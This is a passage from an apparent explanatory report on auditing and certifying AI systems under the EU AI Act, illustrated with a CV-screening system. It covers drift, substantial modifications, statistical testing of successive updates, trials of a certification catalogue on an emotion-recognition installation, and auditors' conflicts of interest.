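| Drift in the applications | Repeat if the format of CVs changes | Draw new samples | Correct the system if it exceeds a limit |
| New kind of attack | Write a recipe and test it | Test the queue if the attack causes deferrals | Review the cybersecurity measures |
| Fewer recruiters or a new review screen | Repeat the attacks on the queue | Test the queue and the recruiters' corrections | Review human oversight |
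| Amended law | Retest if the limits change | Retest if the limits change | Review the affected duties |

If a supplier updates its model automatically, the company may not notice that its certificate has lapsed. The contract should require advance notice of updates and let the company keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

A certificate can also become less reliable while the certified files stay the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Similarly, the screening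 system could perform worse if a job board reformatted the CVs it passes on.

To detect such changes without new labels, a company can compare current inputs with the test data. Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much harm a shift in the inputs can do:

change in error rate ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two periods in the probability of any set of inputs. If d is 0.02, the error rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points, or 200 extra errors in 10,000 applications. This limit holds only if the right answer for each input stays the same. A rise of 2 points is also large for a company that allows wrongful rejections in only 1 per cent of cases. An input alarm should therefore lead to a check on freshly labelled applications, as Schweighofer and colleagues recommend.

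They leave a harder question to future research, which is how to tell whether the applications look different because the domain has changed or because the original definition covered only part of it. In the second case, the certificate was too broad from the start.

### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". According to CERRE, Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page has slightly wider wording, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system.

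CERRE applies the rule to a retailer that buys a system for screening applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. CERRE also describes four smaller changes whose status is less clear:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
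- It retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model.

Whether a change counts depends largely on what the initial assessment anticipated. CERRE wants regulators to publish examples of changes that do and don't count, as they have for medical devices. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines. CERRE's members, who include Microsoft and Apple, supported or commented on the series to which the paper belongs, and such companies would benefit from clear exemptions. Even so, CERRE is right that it is unclear which changes count.

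An employer that substantially modifies a system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the original provider must tell the employer about known limitations and failure modes and, where necessary, give it technical access for testing.

The law makes an exception for planned changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. The general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes. The recruitment company could plan to retrain every month on the same kind of data, for the same purpose, and to use a new version only if it stays within the certified limits. A plan that only said "retrain as necessary" would be too vague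 to assess.

Under this exception, a retrained model can legally count as the same system even though the error rates on its certificate no longer apply. An unchanged model can also stop counting as the same system if it is used for a new purpose, such as promotions.

Even a full reassessment does not have to repeat every test. CERRE cites EU product guidance under which providers can keep evidence about aspects that a change does not affect. But the provider should have to show that an aspect is unaffected. For example, a new hidden-text filter might seem to affect only robustness to manipulation, but it could also delete pale grey text from an honest applicant's CV.

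### How long a certificate lasts

TÜV AUSTRIA carries out a monitoring audit every year and recertifies the system after three years. The audited company makes nearly three million rejections between audits, so a single visit can't replace the company's own monitoring. The auditors should check whether the company drew its weekly samples, what they showed and what it did when a result exceeded a limit.

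The AI Act sets longer periods for certificates from notified bodies. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives a maximum of four years for uses listed in Annex III and five for AI in products covered by Annex I. The notified body can extend a certificate for the same period after a reassessment. These rules don't apply to the recruitment company, which assesses its own system. That could change, because Article 43 lets the Commission require assessment by a notified body for other Annex III uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors are available.

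When a system no longer meets the requirements, a notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw its certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Voluntary schemes would benefit from copying these rules. For example, if a new attack worked only on two-column CVs, the assessor could exclude that format from the certificate until the company had repaired the filter.

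The notified body that assessed a system may also lose its designation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, its certificates can remain provisionally valid in some cases. The national authority must confirm that the systems pose no risk, and another body must take responsibility and finish its assessment within twelve months.

### Testing one update after another

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that a model that is never updated is not safe either, because its performance can drift. The paper's method for approving updates controls errors mainly because it can abstain, for instance by referring patients to human experts. The recruitment company could likewise send more files to recruiters until a new version has passed.

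But testing a series of updates raises the risk of at least one false pass, just as testing several requirements does. If the company tested twelve monthly versions that were all exactly at the limit, that risk would be 46 per cent.

A second problem with reusing the same test data is that developers learn something about the data from each result, so they may unintentionally fit the next version to that sample. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) limit this by telling developers only whether a version passed.

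Even that answer can influence the next version. The developers might build one second version after a pass and a different one after a failure, then any of four third versions, and so on. Over T tests, this makes 2ᵀ − 1 possible versions. A Bonferroni correction divides α by that number:

| Tests on the same data | Possible versions | Level for each test | Failure-free cases for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
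| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 299 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.0033 | 568 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.000012 | 1,126 |

The sample grows by only about 69 cases for each further test. Feng and colleagues still consider the correction too strict when most updates are improvements or closely resemble each other. Their methods reuse the share of α from each version that passes and account for similarities between versions. In their experiments, these methods approved substantially more good updates while controlling the risk of false passes.

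The recruitment company can't reuse its sample of rejected applications after an update, because the new version will reject different people. A reusable sample would have to be drawn from all applications and labelled, and it would still become outdated. The company receives 10,000 applications a day, so it is better off drawing a fresh sample for each update.

Fresh samples still require a correction for repeated testing. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two methods. In fixed-sequence testing, the auditors test each version at the full 0.05 level, but the first failure ends the series. The fallback procedure divides the 0.05 among the planned updates. When a version passes, its level is added to the next version's share, and when it fails, that level is lost. With four updates and equal shares, a series might go like this:

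| Version | Level | Failure-free sample for a 1% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0125 | 437 | Pass |
| Second | 0.025 | 368 | Pass |
| Third | 0.0375 | 327 | Fail |
| Fourth | 0.0125 | 437 | Pass |

Recruiters would need about 73 hours to read the largest of these samples. The fallback procedure suits a company that expects an occasional failure.

The auditors should compare every version with the fixed limits as well as with the previous version. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines "bio-creep", a gradual decline in performance over updates that each look acceptable. If each version may be 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, ten updates can lose 2 points. Comparing each version with the original model prevents this decline, but according to the paper, repeating such tests without correcting the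 significance level for the number of tests gives no guarantee against false passes.

Retraining can also make a model worse on cases it used to handle well, known as catastrophic forgetting. A model retrained on this year's CVs might do badly when an older style returns, so the auditors should keep testing old types of application that remain in the domain.

### Two trials of a certification catalogue

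Two trials by researchers in Graz show what can stop an assessor from reaching a decision. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to RIOT, an art installation built around a film. A webcam records the viewer's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the result determines how the film continues.

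The public documents didn't identify the installation's exact model or the emotions it was trained to recognise, so the researchers had to assume both. They rated four of the catalogue's six dimensions as medium risk and examined two, reliability and fairness. They found that reliability could be certified after better testing and documentation, but that fairness would first need major improvements because nobody had defined the relevant groups or measures.

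The original developers no longer worked on the system. The lead developer answered questions, but nobody could supply missing tests or make repairs, so the only possible verdicts were "certifiable" and "not certifiable". The catalogue was thorough but slow to use. It had near-duplicate questions, gave little guidance on how to answer them and relied on documents without examining the code directly. The researchers couldn't use TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue because it wasn't fully public.

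In the first trial, the model's performance had been judged good enough for its purpose. For the second, described in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the model so that they could fix any problems they found. The rebuilt version was right about 54 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was only 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four emotions. The accuracy figures in the documents had not shown this low confidence.

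They then enlarged the network, added data and labelled the images by gender, race and age:

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for women / men | Not reported | 69.8% / 66.2% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 45.6% |

The researchers concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded their minimum of 60 per cent, but two other results are less reassuring. If its confidence of 78.7 per cent is an average over all answers, the model is now about 10 points too confident. A fallback that relied on that confidence would hand over too few cases.

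Accuracy for people over 70 was also well below the 60 per cent minimum. The researchers couldn't find more training data for this group and accepted the weakness because older people weren't the installation's main audience. They say the problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. A certificate for the installation should therefore list this group under its exclusions.

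The researchers did not assess the other four dimensions in the trial, so they have no result for data protection or deliberate attacks. They also could not show that the system complied with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and using it does not replace the legal procedure. They had built, improved and judged the model themselves, and acknowledge that an independent assessment would provide further validation.

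### Who pays, who gets access and who may publish

The company being certified usually chooses and pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. Yearly audits make this worse, because an assessor who withdraws a certificate after the first year loses the fees for the following years. The recruitment company could agree to pay a fixed fee for all three years, whatever the assessor finds.

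Advice before certification creates another conflict of interest. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of TÜV AUSTRIA, a university and a research centre, helped develop the Trusted AI scheme. According to the press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (APA-OTS, 2026), clients can start with an analysis of what they still lack and finish with certification by TÜV AUSTRIA. TÜV AUSTRIA may therefore have to judge a system that its own joint venture helped prepare. This doesn't show that any certificate is wrong, but a client should ask whether different people do the two jobs and whether the certificate mentions the connection.

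The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) warns that developers may pick whichever certification framework suits them best unless governments set clear objectives. It also calls for certificates based on checks of both the organisation and the product, which would make it harder to present good management as proof of a good model.

The auditors' access determines what they can find. For the screening system, they need the weights, the logs, the review queue and a copy of the live system for fault injection. They should also draw the random samples of applications themselves, because the company could leave out difficult ones. If the company refuses any of this access, the certificate should record the refusal.

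Publication rights matter most when a system fails, because a company whose contract keeps failures secret can try one assessor after another and show employers only the pass. A model exactly at the limit would have a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. Under the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex 7*, a provider must declare in writing that it hasn't filed the same application with another body. A voluntary scheme could require the same declaration and a list of earlier failures.

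Some evaluators now working inside AI laboratories can publish without the developer's approval, subject to limited redactions. The screening system's auditors could have a similar right, with a delay for details of attacks that the company hasn't yet blocked. They should also keep the certificate's status public. TÜV AUSTRIA's website has a page for checking certificates, and such a register is most useful if it also shows suspensions and restrictions. An employer who saved the certificate in March 2028 could then find out in 2029 that it no longer covered the version in use.
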